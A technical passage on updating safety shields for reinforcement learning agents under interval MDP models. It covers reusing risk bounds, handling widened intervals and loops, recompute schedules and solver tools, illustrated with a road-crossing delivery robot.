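Solvers for integer programs usually start by allowing fractional answers. If $M$ is 1, permitting 97% of an action loosens its inequality by three percentage points, which may be enough for an unsafe combination to satisfy it. The solver must then try the action as fully permitted and as forbidden, and each further choice can double the number of cases.

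Huynh and colleagues didn't measure how run time changes as intervals narrow, but it probably doesn't rise or fall steadily. When the intervals are very wide, even the safest policy may fail the specification, which ordinary robust sweeps can detect. When they are very narrow, allowing all actions together may meet the specification, which is also easy to check. The slow cases lie in between, and training may pass through them as data arrive. If every update took as long as synthesis for the largest vehicle model with the vertex encoding, ten updates would take about seven hours.

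### Reusing the previous risk bound

Synthesis doesn't have to start again after each update to the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues accept a risk bound $\beta$ if another robust sweep doesn't raise it in any state. With the old intervals, this test is $B_{\text{old}}(\beta)\le\beta$, where $B_{\text{old}}$ is one sweep.

If every new uncertainty set lies inside the old one, no action's worst case can get worse. Therefore

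$$B_{\text{new}}(\beta)\le B_{\text{old}}(\beta)\le\beta,$$

and the old $\beta$ also meets the condition for the new model. The old shield stays sound too, because every MDP in the new model was already in the old one. The program can continue sweeping from the old $\beta$, and the result is a valid upper bound after each sweep.

Suppose the delivery robot has stalled in the road and keeps trying to cross until it either reaches the far side or crashes. With the earlier intervals, the worst case for each attempt is a 10% chance of a crash, a 40% chance of stalling again and a 50% chance of success, which gives a total risk of 16.7%. New data lower the upper bound for a crash to 4%. The worst-case chance of stalling then rises to 46%, and the total risk falls to 7.4%. The program can approach this figure from either side:

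| Sweeps | Starting from zero | Starting from the old bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 7.8% |

With a limit of 10%, the program can safely permit another attempt after two sweeps from the old bound. It can't use the figures in the middle column yet because they are all too low.

Starting from the old bound doesn't save any sweeps in this example because the risk has changed so much. It helps more when updates are small. If an update lowers the worst-case risk from 7.5% to 7.4%, the old bound is 74 times closer to the answer than zero is. Starting from it saves five or six sweeps here, and about 430 in a model where each sweep removes 1% of the error. The saving tends to grow later in training because the intervals change less from one update to the next.

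A budget shield can switch to the lower $\beta$ mid-episode, because the agent's remaining budget is at least the old minimum for its state and therefore at least the new one. For the integer program, the old set of permitted actions still meets the specification, so the solver can start from it and search for a larger set.

The method is less useful for a shield with a fixed horizon, because another sweep computes the risk for one more step instead of improving the estimate for the same number of steps. The old values are still valid upper bounds for each number of steps, but computing the new values requires repeating all 100 sweeps.

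### When intervals widen

The argument requires the new intervals to lie inside the old ones. With LUI, a prior-data conflict can widen or move an interval, and the old shield may then be too permissive.

Ordinary confidence intervals can also widen. One crash in 110 crossings gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound just below 5%, but a crash on the next crossing raises it to about 6.4%. A program can keep the intervals nested by intersecting each new one with the earlier ones, provided it uses a confidence sequence or divides the allowed error among the updates.

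The old bound $\beta$ may still be valid after an interval widens, since the interval may belong to an action that the safest policy doesn't use. The program can check in a single sweep whether $B_{\text{new}}(\beta)\le\beta$ holds in every state. If it does, $\beta$ is valid for the new model, and the program can build a sound shield from it and the new intervals. If the check fails, the program has to compute a new bound, for example by starting again from zero, and the agent shouldn't rely on the old shield in the meantime.

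### When loops keep the bound too high

Over an unlimited horizon, sweeping down from an old bound can stop too early. Suppose an expert estimates a 0 to 0.1% chance per step that a vehicle mounts the kerb and hits the waiting robot. In the worst case, a robot that waits forever will eventually be hit, so the safest plan is to cross, with a worst-case risk of 10%. The city then installs a barrier that makes kerb accidents impossible, and new data lower the upper bound for crossing to 4%.

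The robot can now wait forever without risk, so the correct value at the kerb is zero. But the program calculates the risk of waiting from its current value for the kerb. In the first sweep, it calculates a risk of 10% for waiting and 4% for crossing, so it sets the kerb's value to 4%. In the next sweep, it calculates 4% for both, and the value stops changing. With a limit of 3%, the program would find no acceptable action, even though waiting is safe. A program that starts from zero gets the right answer immediately.

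This problem arose because the lower bound of zero allowed a transition to disappear from the graph. If all lower bounds are positive and the graph stays the same, a state where the agent can avoid danger forever has zero risk in the old model and keeps that value. But if the program has added a small safety margin to $\beta$ in every state, the margin can remain indefinitely in loops among these states. The program can remove the excess by searching the graph for states from which the agent can certainly avoid danger and setting their risk to zero.

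With lower bounds of zero, nature can also keep the agent in a loop. Suppose a stalled robot frees itself with a probability between 0 and 10% per step and then faces a crash risk of 5%, down from 20% in the old model. The program keeps its stored worst-case value of 20% instead of lowering it to 5%, because it can assume that the robot never gets free. Restarting from zero fixes this, but setting only the certainly safe states to zero doesn't, because the robot could still crash. Both errors make the shield too cautious, not unsafe.

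Loops cause a more serious error in the integer programs as Huynh and colleagues print them. Suppose a robot can wait or make a move that always reaches its goal, and the specification requires it to reach the goal with a probability of at least 65%. If the program sets the value of the starting state to 1, the inequalities for both actions hold, so it permits both. But a robot that always waits never reaches the goal. The proof assumes that every solution of the inequalities is a lower bound on the success probability, which is false when the agent can loop. The version for avoiding an unsafe state doesn't have this flaw, because its inequalities are reversed and every solution is an upper bound on the risk.

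### When to recompute the shield

Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield after a fixed number of episodes, while Suilen and colleagues update their model when any visit count has doubled. A fixed schedule is simple, but its updates become less useful over time. Going from 100,000 to 101,000 samples of an action narrows its Hoeffding interval by only 0.5%, whereas doubling the samples always narrows it by 29%.

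For a single action, the doubling rule needs at most 16 updates between the first visit and the 100,000th. But Suilen and colleagues also apply the rule to each transition's count. In their slippery grid, the 400 state-action pairs and 1,450 transitions could in theory trigger almost 30,000 updates if each count reached 100,000. The actual number would be much lower because many counts double in the same batch. A designer could reduce it further by ignoring actions whose status the new data can't change. For example, with the default LUI interval and a strength of 10, the robot needs at least 190 crossings without a crash before the upper bound falls to 5%. A threshold shield can't permit crossing before then, so it doesn't need to be recomputed to check.

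By the reuse argument, an update can wait if all the intervals have narrowed, because the old shield is still sound and the delay only restricts the agent more than necessary. If an interval has widened, a delay can be unsafe. The program could therefore check for wider intervals after every episode and recompute the shield immediately if the old bound fails, but wait for a doubling before it permits new actions. The update frequency also changed what agents learned in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, so computing time isn't the only consideration.

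### Updating only part of the model

New data about one action can change the risk only in states from which the agent can reach that action. If the robot passes ten roads in order and never turns back, records from the seventh road can't affect the calculated risk at the eighth, ninth or tenth. The program can keep those values and recompute the risk backwards from the seventh.

If the robot can return to earlier roads, a change in one place may affect the whole model, though the effect is often small. A program can keep a list of states whose values may have changed. It updates a state from the list and, if the value has changed noticeably, adds the states that lead to it. When all the intervals have narrowed, the program can stop at any time, because a mix of new and old bounds is still a valid upper bound. When intervals have widened, it has to finish propagating every increase before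 the agent can use the new shield.

Policy iteration can also reuse earlier computation by starting from the old policy. But Pérez speeds the method up by discarding actions that can't be optimal, and the program has to restore them after an update because narrower intervals can make a different action the safest, as the example with the fast and medium actions showed.

### Tools and tested methods

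Suilen and colleagues built their learning method on PRISM, a model checker that, like Storm, handles interval models. Huynh and colleagues used PRISM to read the models and the commercial solver Gurobi to solve the integer programs, so their timings mainly measure Gurobi. They also cite IntervalMDP.jl, which speeds up value iteration for interval MDPs, and IMPaCT, another specialised tool, but did not time either.

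The number of states alone doesn't predict how long robust values take to compute either. In their sensitivity study, Badings and colleagues took longer to compute the robust value for 20,000 states than Reed and Lahijanian took to compute a whole shield for 51,450 states, although the two studies used different models and software.

The argument for continuing from an old $\beta$ follows from the definitions of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Neither they nor Galesloot and colleagues test it, because neither group updates a shield. Brorholt and colleagues do, but they compute a new shield at every update. Heck and colleagues test the closest method, which keeps a shield's permissions when extending it, but only for transition probabilities that are known exactly and never change.
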